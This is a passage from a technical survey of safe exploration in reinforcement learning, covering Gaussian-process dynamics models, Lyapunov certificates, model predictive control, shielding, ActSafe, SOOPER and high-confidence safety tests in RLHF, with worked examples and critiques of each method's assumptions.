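The rover methods assume that the agent knows where each action leads and has to learn which places are safe. Many machines instead have known safety limits but uncertain dynamics. For example, the designer of a pole-balancing robot can state exactly how far the pole may tilt, but may not know how the pole will respond to a push because its mass or joint friction is uncertain. In this setting, the numeric feedback is the state the agent observes after each action, and the confidence intervals are for the next state instead of $g$.

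Designers usually have a rough physical model to start from. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, and Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, both write the dynamics as

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)=f_0(s_t,a_t)+e(s_t,a_t),$$

where $f_0$ is the rough model and $e$ is its unknown error. A GP learns $e$ from the differences between predicted and observed states. If $e$ has a bounded RKHS norm, the agent gets an interval of $\pm\beta\sigma$ around each coordinate of the next state.

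### How uncertainty grows along a prediction

The agent needs intervals for more than one step ahead, because a car that is on the road now may already be moving too fast to stay there. But the agent can't reuse the one-step interval unchanged for the second step, since it doesn't know exactly where that step will start.

For example, a car's state $s$ could be its distance in metres from the centre of the lane. Without steering, this offset grows by 20% per step, and a steering action $a$ adds to it directly, so $f_0(s,a)=1.2s+a$. Suppose the GP predicts an error $e$ of zero, to within 0.05 metres, and $e$ has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1.

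The car starts at an offset of exactly 0.5 metres and steers by $-0.3$. The model predicts 0.3, so the next offset lies between 0.25 and 0.35. The car then steers by $-0.26$, and the model predicts 0.1. This second prediction has three sources of error. The car may have started the second step up to 0.05 metres from the predicted position, which the dynamics stretch to $1.2\times0.05=0.06$. The GP may again be wrong by up to 0.05. The GP's interval also bounds the model's error only at the predicted position, and the error at the car's actual position may differ by up to $0.1\times0.05=0.005$. In total, the second prediction can be off by up to 0.115 metres, more than twice the half-width after one step.

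Koller and colleagues do the same calculation in several dimensions. They enclose the possible states in an ellipsoid, pass it through a linear approximation of $f_0$, and enlarge the result to cover the GP's uncertainty and all approximation errors. Every ellipsoid contains the true state as long as the GP intervals are correct.

If the car fixes its steering actions in advance, the half-width grows by a factor of about 1.3 per step. The planner can slow this growth by accounting for corrections the car will make along the way. In the last column below, the car steers back by 0.9 metres for every metre it is away from the prediction.

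| Step | Half-width with fixed steering | Half-width with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 2.13 | 0.088 |

Without corrections, the interval is wider than the lane after ten steps, but corrections keep it at or below 0.089, provided the GP remains equally accurate along the whole path.

### Certifying a controller with a Lyapunov function

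Berkenkamp and colleagues look for a quantity that the controller reduces at every step. A one-step check is then enough to prove that the system stays safe forever, so they avoid long predictions.

A *Lyapunov function* $v$ is a smooth function that is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else. In a mechanical system, the total energy is often a good candidate. Let $V(\rho)$ be the set of states where $v(s)\le\rho$, and suppose that a controller $\pi$ satisfies

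$$v\big(f(s,\pi(s))\big)<v(s)$$

for every state in $V(\rho)$ except the goal. A system that starts in $V(\rho)$ can then never leave, because $v$ would have to increase. If the dynamics are continuous, it also converges to the goal. A set with these two properties is called a *region of attraction*, and here safety means never leaving it.

Since the agent doesn't know $f$, it requires $v$ to decrease for every next state that its interval allows. For the car, we can use $v(s)=s^2$ and the controller $\pi(s)=-0.6s$. From an offset of 0.5, the next offset is at most 0.35, so $v$ falls from 0.25 to at most 0.1225, and the check succeeds. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a simpler but looser upper bound, which adds $L_v\beta\sigma$ to the value of $v$ at the predicted state, where $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of $v$. For offsets up to 1 metre, $L_v$ is 2, so the bound is $0.09+2\times0.05=0.19$.

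No computer can check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid and demands extra decrease to cover the gaps. If every state is within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, the condition at each grid point is

$$u_n(s,\pi(s))<v(s)-\big(L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v\big)\tau,$$

where $u_n$ is the upper bound on the next value of $v$, and $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the controller. In the example $L_f=1.3$ and $L_\pi=0.6$, so the factor in front of $\tau$ is 6.16. At an offset of 0.5 there is only 0.06 to spare, which means that $\tau$ must be below 0.01. A strip of road 2 metres wide then needs about 100 grid points. With the same resolution, a system with two state variables would need 10,000 points and one with four would need 100 million. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary.

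The check also fails close to the goal. With this controller and a GP accurate to 0.05, a car at offset $s$ might move to $0.6s+0.05$, which is closer to the goal only if $s > 0.125$. The theory covers such states by assuming that an initial controller already achieves the required decrease in a small region around the goal. That assumption can't hold exactly right next to the goal, because $v$ would have to become negative to make up for the gaps in the grid. The certificate therefore shows only that the system gets close to the goal, and the designer has to know separately that the initial controller can hold it there.

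### Exploring inside the certified region

The algorithm would learn little about the rest of the region if it always steered the system toward the goal, so it also tries other actions. These may increase $v$, provided that the upper bound $u_n$ for the next state is at most $\rho$. The next state is then still in $V(\rho)$, and the certified controller can bring the system back from there. Among the actions that meet this condition, the algorithm picks the one whose effect on $v$ is most uncertain.

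After each measurement, the agent updates the GP and looks for a controller with a larger certified region. If the new controller's region is smaller, the agent can go back to the old one, whose certificate is still valid.

The agent can collect data to improve the model only inside the region, and it can enlarge the region only if the model is accurate enough. Suppose the car can steer by at most 0.3 metres per step. Full steering brings it from an offset $s$ to $1.2s-0.3$, plus the model error. To be sure that the offset shrinks, the agent needs an error bound below $0.3-0.2s$. With a perfect model, it could certify offsets up to 1.5 metres.

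Suppose the initial region reaches 0.5 metres and measurements there show that the error is zero to within 0.01. Beyond the region, the error bound rises by 0.1 per metre. The agent can then certify offsets up to 1.13 metres. After measuring the error in the new part of the region, it can certify up to 1.34 metres, and repeating the process gives 1.41, then 1.44, converging to 1.45. At that point the agent can't use the model to certify a larger region, and no measurement inside the region would improve the model. This equilibrium depends on how accurately the agent can measure the error. If it could measure only to within 0.05, the region would stop growing at 1.25 metres.

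Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for an idealised version of their algorithm. If the GP intervals and Lipschitz constants are correct, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction, and no exploratory action takes the system out of it. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm has also certified at least as many state-action pairs as a learner given the next value of $v$ to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere in its safe set. This exploration guarantee assumes that the agent can reach any state in the region to take a measurement. Their implementation drops the guarantee to save computation.

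They tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it back up once it had tilted too far. The rough model had the wrong mass and no friction. The initial controller, which was optimal for that model, was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the algorithm had trained a neural-network controller with a much larger certified region, which lay inside the true stable region. The pendulum never fell.

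The experiment's only comparison was with the initial controller, so it doesn't show how often a less careful method would have dropped the pendulum. Berkenkamp and colleagues also fixed $\beta$ at 2, which they note makes a decrease highly probable at each state separately rather than at every state simultaneously. Since a region is certified only if the decrease holds everywhere in it, the theorem does not cover this experiment.

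### Plans that end where a backup policy works

A Lyapunov certificate requires one controller that works throughout the region. SafeMPC, by Koller and colleagues, instead uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the resulting state.

A plan that is safe through its last step may still lead to an accident afterwards. For example, a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall 50 metres away and can brake by 5 metres per second every second. A controller that plans only two seconds ahead may keep the speed constant, because the car will still be 10 metres from the wall when the plan ends. But the car needs 40 metres to stop, so by then it can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

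SafeMPC rules this out with a condition on the end of the plan. The designer supplies a backup policy and a set of states, $S_{\text{back}}$, from which this policy respects all constraints forever. Each plan consists of $T$ actions and must meet three conditions, whatever the true dynamics within the intervals:

- every predicted ellipsoid lies inside the allowed states,
- every action stays within the limits of the motors,
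- the last ellipsoid lies inside $S_{\text{back}}$.

This keeps a safe action available at every step. Suppose the agent has found a plan $a_0,a_1,\dots,a_{T-1}$ and carries out $a_0$. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it can continue with $a_1,\dots,a_{T-1}$. The old plan covered every state the agent could now be in, so these actions still lead safely into $S_{\text{back}}$, where the backup policy takes over. Any new plan has the same property. The agent starts in $S_{\text{back}}$, where it can use the backup policy immediately. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it therefore never violates a constraint during the run.

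Koller and colleagues don't prove that the planner will always find a new plan. The safety proof doesn't depend on this, but an agent that keeps failing to find a new plan will end up following only its backup policy.

The length of the plan limits what the agent can do. Suppose the backup policy for the car is to stay parked, so every plan must end at a standstill. If a plan has four actions of half a second each, the car has only three actions left to stop after the first, so it can never go faster than 7.5 metres per second. Longer plans would allow higher speeds, but the ellipsoids grow with every step and may become too large to fit into $S_{\text{back}}$.

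This trade-off appeared in a simulated pendulum experiment, where the agent's only aim was to learn the dynamics. With one-step plans, it could explore only just outside $S_{\text{back}}$, and its information gain soon levelled off. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the final ellipsoid was often too large at first, which slowed exploration.

A plan that ends in an emergency stop is also a poor guide to long-term reward. Letting a separate planner choose the best action and then replacing it with the nearest safe one can fail too, as a small example from Koller and colleagues shows. An agent stands at position 0 on a line. The position to its left has a reward of 2 but is unsafe, and the position to its right is safe and has a reward of 1. The planner chooses left, and the nearest safe action is to stay put, so the agent stays at 0 forever. SafeMPC instead makes two plans at once,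 a longer one for reward and a shorter one for safety, and requires them to start with the same action. In the example, the agent would go right.

They tested this on a simulated cart that had to carry an upright pole to a target 0.4 metres from the end of its rail. Each of the six runs had eight episodes of 50 steps. With the safety plan alone, the agent found no reasonable way to do the task. With the reward plan alone and approximate probabilistic constraints, it crashed in a large share of the episodes, and almost every time when it planned only five steps ahead. With both plans, it learned to do the task, although longer safety plans made its performance less steady.

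Koller and colleagues also used $\beta=2$ here, and they designed the backup policies from the true dynamics, which the agent was assumed not to know. Their theorem only assumes that a backup policy exists, and the experiments don't show how to get one for a machine whose dynamics are unknown.

### Letting a learned policy act while recovery is possible

*Shielding* is simpler than SafeMPC, which has to solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step. A neural network proposes an action, and a separate check determines whether the agent takes it or uses a backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines this idea with a GP model of the dynamics.

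The designer provides a linear backup policy and an *invariant set*, which the system never leaves under that policy. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the proposed action once and then followed the backup policy for $N$ steps. If all the predicted ellipsoids lie inside the safe states and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy. As in SafeMPC, this is safe because the previous check showed that the backup policy can recover from the current state.

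The network can learn freely because the shield checks every action, no matter which policy proposed it. The network trains on short simulated runs in the GP model, where unsafe actions do no harm.

The dynamics may include random disturbances, so even a perfect model could not guarantee recovery. The shield instead accepts a small probability $\eta_t$ at step $t$ that recovery fails. By a union bound,

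$$\Pr[\text{no unsafe state in } T \text{ steps}]\ \ge\ 1-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With $\eta_t=10^{-4}$, this bound is about 0.98 for an episode of 200 steps and 0.90 for 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli list the same bounds, although the caption of their table gives $\eta_t$ as $10^{-5}$. A sequence of tolerances that shrinks fast enough would extend the guarantee to a run of unlimited length.

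For the bound to hold, the system must start in the invariant set, the dynamics must be Lipschitz continuous, and the GP intervals, which have their own failure probability $\delta$, must be correct. The shield also assumes that the predicted states are normally distributed. This makes the check fast, but it is only an approximation, because a nonlinear system can turn a normal distribution into a non-normal one. In one of the obstacle-avoidance tasks, 13 of the 21 predicted time steps failed at least one statistical test for normality. The deviations were small, but the bound concerns very rare events, whose probability depends on the tails of the distribution.

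The ellipsoids are also too small to contain the state with the stated probability. They extend $z$ standard deviations from the mean, and Goodall and Belardinelli take $z$ from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives 3.72 for a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that size leaves out 0.8% of the probability, 80 times the tolerance. The one-dimensional value is correct for a single limit on one variable, such as the largest tilt to the left, but the cart-pole task has four such limits, and each must hold at every predicted step. To reach the stated probability, the ellipsoid would need $z=4.85$ for one time step and about 5.5 for 20 steps together. The shield would then intervene more often, so the published returns may be slightly higher than a shield that met the listed bounds would achieve.

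All the experiments were simulations. The table shows five of the ten tasks, with the average return at the end of training and, in brackets, the estimated probability of staying safe. DMPS is an earlier shielding method that uses the exact dynamics. CPO and PPO-Lag have no backup policy and only limit the expected cost.

| Task | GP shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 200 (1.000) | 200 (1.000) | 200 (1.000) | 188 (0.910) |
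| Balance a pole while moving | 30.7 (1.000) | 65.1 (1.000) | 152 (0.980) | 171 (0.811) |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (1.000) | 81.2 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Pass an awkward obstacle | 22.9 (1.000) | 20.2 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

The GP shield was safe in every task by the end of training, and its return was usually close to or higher than that of DMPS. Caution reduced its return most when the agent had to balance the pole while moving, where it earned less than a fifth of PPO-Lag's return.

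The result for the hopping robot provides little information about learning. The shield intervened at every step, so the return of 1,000 came entirely from the backup policy, which kept the robot upright but did not make it hop forward. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends critically on the quality of the backup policy and the size of its invariant set. They computed the backup policies from the equations of the simulated systems, as Koller and colleagues did.

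The table also omits early training, the period that matters most for safe exploration. The shielded agent violated the constraints during this period, before the GP intervals had become reliable. Its first data came from random experience, and it adjusted the kernel's parameters to the data during training. The theorem assumes correct intervals, so these violations don't contradict it, but they mean the agent was not safe throughout training.

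Speed is another obstacle to using the shield on a real machine. For the pole, checking 20 steps ahead once took 1.65 seconds. Testing 5,000 random trajectories instead took 36 seconds, and a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ would require about 46,000 trajectories.

### When the same action can have different results

A rover on sand may skid. Suppose that when it drives east, it reaches the square to the east nine times out of ten, and otherwise slides into the square to the south. SafeMDP would plan as if the rover always went east. If the square to the south is a crater, one in ten of these moves would put the rover in it.

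The rover may know the probability of a skid exactly and still be unable to prevent it, so more data about the dynamics would not help here. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) deals with this case and assumes that the agent knows all transition probabilities but has to learn the safety function, as in the rover problems of the previous section. Its method extends GoOSE, which explores only where this helps to reach a suggested target.

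The agent starts in a set of states where it can always take an action that is certain to be safe. As in SafeMDP, it then adds safe states that it can reach and leave safely.

Randomness makes the conditions for reaching and leaving a state stricter, because one safe path in each direction is no longer enough. A rover that can skid needs a safe way to continue from every square where it might land. In the example, it may drive east only if the square to the south, where it might skid, is also safe and has a way back.

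Moldovan and Abbeel also allowed for random movement, but they accepted a chosen probability of never getting home. Requiring a guaranteed return is safer for a rover that makes thousands of moves, but it may rule out a large area because of one very unlikely skid. The guarantee also depends on correct transition probabilities. If the rover's model gives no chance of skidding on ground that is actually icy, the method will certify squares it should have excluded.

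Shinde and colleagues also apply the method to a robot that has to push unknown objects out of its way, for example in a pantry. The robot can't predict exactly how an object will move or whether it will tip over. They tested this in simulation and on a physical robot arm, and describe the hardware experiments as demonstrations. The earlier pendulum, cart and hopping-robot results all come from simulations.

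## Neural-network models in place of exact bounds

The pendulum and cart experiments of Berkenkamp, Koller and their colleagues involved a handful of state variables and at most a few hundred measurements. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated robots from camera images for 5 million steps. With that many measurements, an exact GP would need to store 25 trillion pairwise covariances, or 200 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Its computing time also grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

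Additional state variables also increase the amount of data a GP needs. Suppose one reading is informative over about one length scale, and each variable ranges over ten length scales. Ten readings then cover a system with one variable, but a system with ten variables needs ten billion.

Images are harder still. A cart with a pole has four state variables, but three 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images of it contain 12,288 numbers. A standard kernel compares two images pixel by pixel. Once the cart has moved by its own width, it covers none of the same pixels as before, so the kernel gives nearly the same similarity for a longer move. A neural network can learn to extract the cart's position from the pixels, but it doesn't provide a formula for its uncertainty.

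### Uncertainty from disagreement

The usual substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained from different random starting weights to predict the next state from the current state and action. The average of their predictions replaces the GP's mean $\mu$, and the standard deviation of their predictions replaces its uncertainty $\sigma$.

Suppose five networks predict a car's next offset from the centre of its lane. On a familiar road they might predict 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 metres, which gives $\sigma=0.014$. On a road unlike any in the data, they might predict 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, which gives $\sigma=0.17$. The networks disagree more on the unfamiliar road because the training data does not constrain their predictions there.

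Disagreement between the networks reveals only errors that they don't share. If all the data come from dry roads, every network may wrongly predict that the car will grip an icy road just as well, and their disagreement would be small despite the error.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its intervals contain the true value as often as they claim to. In ordinary prediction this is a statement about averages, so 90% intervals should contain the truth in about 90% of cases. Safe exploration needs a much stronger property. As and colleagues call a model well calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

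$$|f_j(s,a)-\mu_{n,j}(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(s,a)$$

for every state $s$, action $a$, coordinate $j$ of the next state and episode $n$ simultaneously.

The difference matters because an exploring agent seeks out unfamiliar states. Intervals that are correct for 99% of the collected data may all fail just beyond the region the agent has explored, where it will go next. Engineers can widen a network's intervals until they have the right coverage on test data, but this is little evidence that the intervals are correct for states outside the test data.

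GPs meet the stronger condition if the norm bound and the other assumptions from the section on confidence intervals hold. Neither of the two algorithms below has a proof that its ensemble meets this condition, so the safety theorems don't cover their neural-network versions. The published experiments measure reward and cost rather than how often the intervals contain the true next state.

### ActSafe: certifying whole policies

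ActSafe limits the expected total cost of each episode to a budget $d$. The designer supplies a seed set of policies that meet this limit, and the algorithm then treats policies much as SafeOpt treats options.

Before each episode, it considers every model of the dynamics that is consistent with all its intervals so far. The pessimistic cost $P_n(\pi)$ is the highest expected cost that policy $\pi$ has under any of these models. A new policy $\pi$ joins the certified set if some certified policy $\pi'$ satisfies

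$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d,$$

where $D$ is an upper bound on how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$. If the budget is 25 and $P_n(\pi')$ is 18, the algorithm can add any policy with $D\le7$.

This allows only tiny policy changes, because one different action can affect the cost of every later step. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, $D\le7$ means the new actions may shift each next state by at most about 0.000007 standard deviations of the noise.

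ActSafe estimates cost pessimistically and information optimistically. In its first phase, it ignores reward and chooses the certified policy and plausible model that together predict the most uncertainty along the agent's path. Measurements along that path narrow the intervals, which lowers the pessimistic cost estimates and adds policies to the certified set. In the second phase, it chooses a policy based on reward. ActSafe has to certify the whole policy before an episode starts because it never switches to a known safe policy partway through.

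The theorem assumes that

- the dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, and all policies are continuous,
- the noise is normal and independent from step to step,
- the dynamics have a bounded RKHS norm,
- the seed policies are safe.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent uses then has an expected cost within the budget. After enough episodes, the algorithm also finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could reach from the seed in a given number of expansions. But the required number of episodes contains the factor $T^6$, where $T$ is the episode length, and this factor is $10^{18}$ for episodes of 1,000 steps.

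### What ActSafe does in practice

No computer can keep track of the certified set in a space of continuous policies, so the implementation uses a simpler test. It accepts any policy whose worst predicted cost under the current intervals is at most $d$. A policy that differs greatly from all the certified ones might pass, so the policies that pass are not always a subset of the original certified set, although As and colleagues describe them as one. The test is still safe if the intervals are correct, because the true dynamics are then among the models it covers. However, the seed policies may fail the test while model uncertainty is high, so the agent might have no certified policy to start with.

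The experiments closest to the theory used GPs to explore a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes each. The agent incurred a cost if the pendulum turned too fast or the cart moved too far from the centre. ActSafe incurred no cost, but a method that used only the GP's mean and OPAX, which explored without constraints, both did. ActSafe then earned less reward than either method when it had to swing the pole up.

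Even these experiments only approximated the worst case. The program simulated several trajectories, drew a new random model error at every step, and used the highest cost among them. Real model errors tend to persist, as when a model underestimates friction at every step. Over 100 steps, errors in the same direction can add up to 100 times a single error, whereas independent errors typically add up to about 10 times a single error. The highest simulated cost may therefore be well below the true worst case.

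For images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of recurrent networks, which have a memory of earlier images. Each network compresses what it has seen into a short list of numbers and predicts how that list will change. Pessimism now consists of an addition to the predicted cost at each step,

$$c(s,a)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|,$$

where a large enough $\lambda$ would give a true upper bound if the model were calibrated. As and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune.

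They also state that safety is impractical when the network has random weights and no prior knowledge. In each run, the agent therefore first collects data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 200 of the 5,000 episodes. On a real robot, someone would have to supervise this period or replace it with data collection in a simulator.

The main tests used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot had to avoid obstacles while reaching a goal, pressing buttons or pushing a box. The safety budget was 25 per episode. ActSafe's baselines were LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, which also learn a model from images, and CPO, which learns without a model. After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the budget much less than the baselines and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The budget comparison uses averages over 50 episodes at a time, so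 it may hide individual episodes that went far over the budget.

In harder versions of the three tasks, the robot received a reward only near its goal. ActSafe found much better policies than an agent that pursued reward from the start. The first phase is useful here because an agent that has never received a reward doesn't know what to pursue. ActSafe exceeded the budget once, in the goal task.

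ActSafe's low costs came from its policy optimiser as well as its uncertainty estimates. The optimiser adds a penalty that grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches the budget. With a different standard optimiser and the same warm-up data, ActSafe no longer stayed within the budget. The penalty-based optimiser has its own safety theorem, but one condition is that its estimates of costs and gradients are unbiased, and As and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally satisfy it. They ran no tests on hardware.

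### SOOPER: switching to a known policy in time

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), avoids the unprotected warm-up by starting from a cautious policy that already works, called the *prior policy*. This policy can come from a simulator or existing data, and it serves as a backup throughout learning.

Before each action, SOOPER asks what would happen if the agent took that action and then followed the prior policy. Let $c_{<t}$ be the discounted cost so far in the episode, and let $Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the predicted cost from now on, including an addition of $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ at every step for the model's uncertainty. The agent may take action $a_t$ if

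$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Otherwise, the prior policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 25 and there is no discounting. The agent has already incurred a cost of 12, the prior policy would add 7, and the allowance for uncertainty is 4. The total is 23, so the agent can continue. If the cost so far rises to 15 and nothing else changes, the total is 26 and the agent must switch to the prior policy.

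Goodall and Belardinelli's shield makes a similar check but requires the backup policy to avoid every unsafe state with high probability, whereas SOOPER requires only that the expected total cost stay within the budget. SOOPER's safety proof assumes that once the prior policy takes over, it keeps control for the rest of the episode. The rule as printed repeats the test at every step, which would let the agent switch back from the prior policy, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

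Between episodes, a second policy learns in simulated runs of the model. A run ends whenever the test would switch to the prior policy, and the second policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point on. If that estimate is 40 and a different safe route would earn 55, the second policy earns more by taking that route than by relying on the prior policy.

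The learner also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which is the optimistic part of SOOPER. The bonus encourages exploration while the agent pursues reward, so SOOPER doesn't need ActSafe's separate first phase.

### What the SOOPER theorems require

The theorems assume normal noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known RKHS norm bound and a calibrated model. They also require the prior policy to meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. Under these assumptions, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$.

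For this, the weight $\lambda$ must be

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $m$ is the number of state variables and $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the maximum of the kernel. For $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $m=4$, $\beta=3$ and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}=0.1$, the weight is 8,910. A model uncertainty of just 0.00003 at every step would then add about 27 to the predicted cost, more than the whole budget in the example. To reduce the uncertainty to that level by repetition alone, the agent would need about 11 million measurements of the same action in the same state. With the proved weight, SOOPER would therefore hand control to the prior policy almost immediately. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues instead vary the weight as a setting. On the cart-pole task, larger values kept the cost within the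 budget more reliably, while smaller ones gave higher reward.

A second theorem bounds the regret over $N$ episodes by a constant times $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain after about $N\ln N$ steps. The ActSafe theorem does not bound the reward lost during the first phase. With a squared exponential kernel, $\Gamma$ grows so slowly that SOOPER's average regret per episode goes to zero. But if $\Gamma$ grows faster than $N^{1/7}$, which the known bounds for many Matérn kernels allow, the regret bound grows faster than $N$ and no longer guarantees any improvement.

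The implementation also departs from the proofs by estimating $Q$ with a neural network that learns from simulated runs. The allowance $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ covers uncertainty about the dynamics but not the errors this network makes.

| | ActSafe as proved | ActSafe for images | SOOPER as proved | SOOPER as implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GP | Ensemble of recurrent networks | Calibrated model with a norm bound | Ensemble of networks |
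| Allowance for uncertainty | Worst model within the intervals | Disagreement times a tuned weight | Uncertainty times the proved weight | Disagreement times a chosen weight |
| Predicted cost | Exact expected value | Estimate from simulated runs | Exact expected value | Estimate by a learned network |
| Starting point | Known safe policies | 200,000 steps without a safety penalty | Prior policy safe under every plausible model | Prior policy from a simulator or data |

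### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong physics, such as an incorrect pole length, and then continued training with SOOPER in simulators with the correct physics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also uses a backup policy, and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, which have no safety guarantee during learning. All methods started from the same prior policy. SOOPER was the only method that always stayed within the budget across the five tasks. On each task, its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget. As with ActSafe, the reported costs are averages, here over 128 episodes.

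SOOPER also stayed within its cost budget on a cart-pole task with image observations. An image encoder from the prior policy's training reduced the images to a short list of features, so the ensemble didn't have to learn from raw pixels. In another test, random disturbances of up to 0.25 affected the actions, which ranged from −1 to 1. The average cost stayed within the budget, even though the theorem assumes a different kind of noise. These results depend on a sufficiently cautious prior policy.

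The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. Its controller made 60 decisions per second, with delays in both the motors and the position measurements. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. SOOPER also improved safely on a prior policy trained from about ten minutes of real driving data.

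This is stronger evidence than a simulation, since nobody had to write down the car's true dynamics. But in the simulated version of this task, the cost of hitting a tyre equals the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a gentle touch adds very little. If the real car used the same cost, it could have hit tyres and still stayed within the budget. With only five runs, a true failure rate of 45% per run would also produce no failures one time in 20.

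### Confidence tests in language-model training

Language-model training can also use a learned numeric cost. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their preferences to score responses. Safe RLHF, a variant, also trains a cost model on judgments of which response in a pair is more harmful. Ideally, every response would stay below a cost limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to enforce with neural networks, so many methods limit only the expected cost.

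Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains the language model on the rest. During training it limits the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so that the model is likely to pass the test later. It then generates responses to the $m$ prompts it set aside and computes the upper bound

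$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma_c}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar c$ and $\hat\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs, and $t$ comes from Student's $t$-distribution. If $U\le0$, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Suppose the average cost is −0.1, the standard deviation is 4 and $\delta=0.1$. With 4,000 prompts, $U$ is about −0.02 and the model passes. With 1,000 prompts, $U$ is about 0.06 and the same model fails, because there is too little evidence.

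If the average cost is normally distributed and future prompts resemble those in the test, the probability that the method returns a model with an expected cost above zero is at most $\delta$. This guarantee applies only to the final model and doesn't limit the cost of responses during training, although in this setup those responses go to the reward and cost models, not to users.

In 30 trials with a small language model and $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, a true failure rate of 10% would produce that result only 4% of the time. However, the training sets were resamples of the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Chittepu and colleagues also tried stricter limits, such as an average cost of −12. Their printed algorithm still compares $U$ with zero, so the proof applies only to a limit of zero.

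Like any limit on expected cost, this one allows a few very harmful responses if the rest are harmless enough. The zero point is also arbitrary because the cost model learns only from differences between two responses. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the human comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a fail. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

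The cost model may also misjudge responses, and more test prompts wouldn't reveal this. *Safety Game* (2025), which chooses among a language model's responses after training, allows for such errors. If every risk score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true risk, the method lowers its limit by $2\varepsilon$, because it uses the difference between two scores. The HC-RLHF theorem has no such term because it treats the learned cost as the quantity to control. Chittepu and colleagues also ran a check without the cost model, in which GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of responses to 100 new prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF in 29%, with the rest tied.

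## Keeping expected total cost within a budget

ActSafe and SOOPER limit the expected total cost of an episode, but their proofs don't cover their neural-network versions. If an environment has few enough states and actions, the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state and what happened next, and the theorems then apply to the algorithm that runs.

Suppose a rover makes the same trip every day and can choose between two routes. The sandy route causes 2 units of wear on its wheels and earns a reward of 4. The rocky route causes 8 units of wear and earns 10. The budget allows an expected wear of 5 per trip. If the rover always takes the same route, it has to take the sandy one to stay within the budget. If it picks a route each morning by tossing a fair coin, its expected wear is 5 and its expected reward is 7. The best policy under a budget may therefore have to be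 random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic best policy.

### Planning with visit probabilities

In an ordinary MDP, the agent can plan backwards from the last step, because the best action in a state depends only on what can happen afterwards. This doesn't work with a budget on expected total cost, because whether the rover can take a rocky shortcut near the end of its trip also depends on the wear expected on all the other paths it might have taken.

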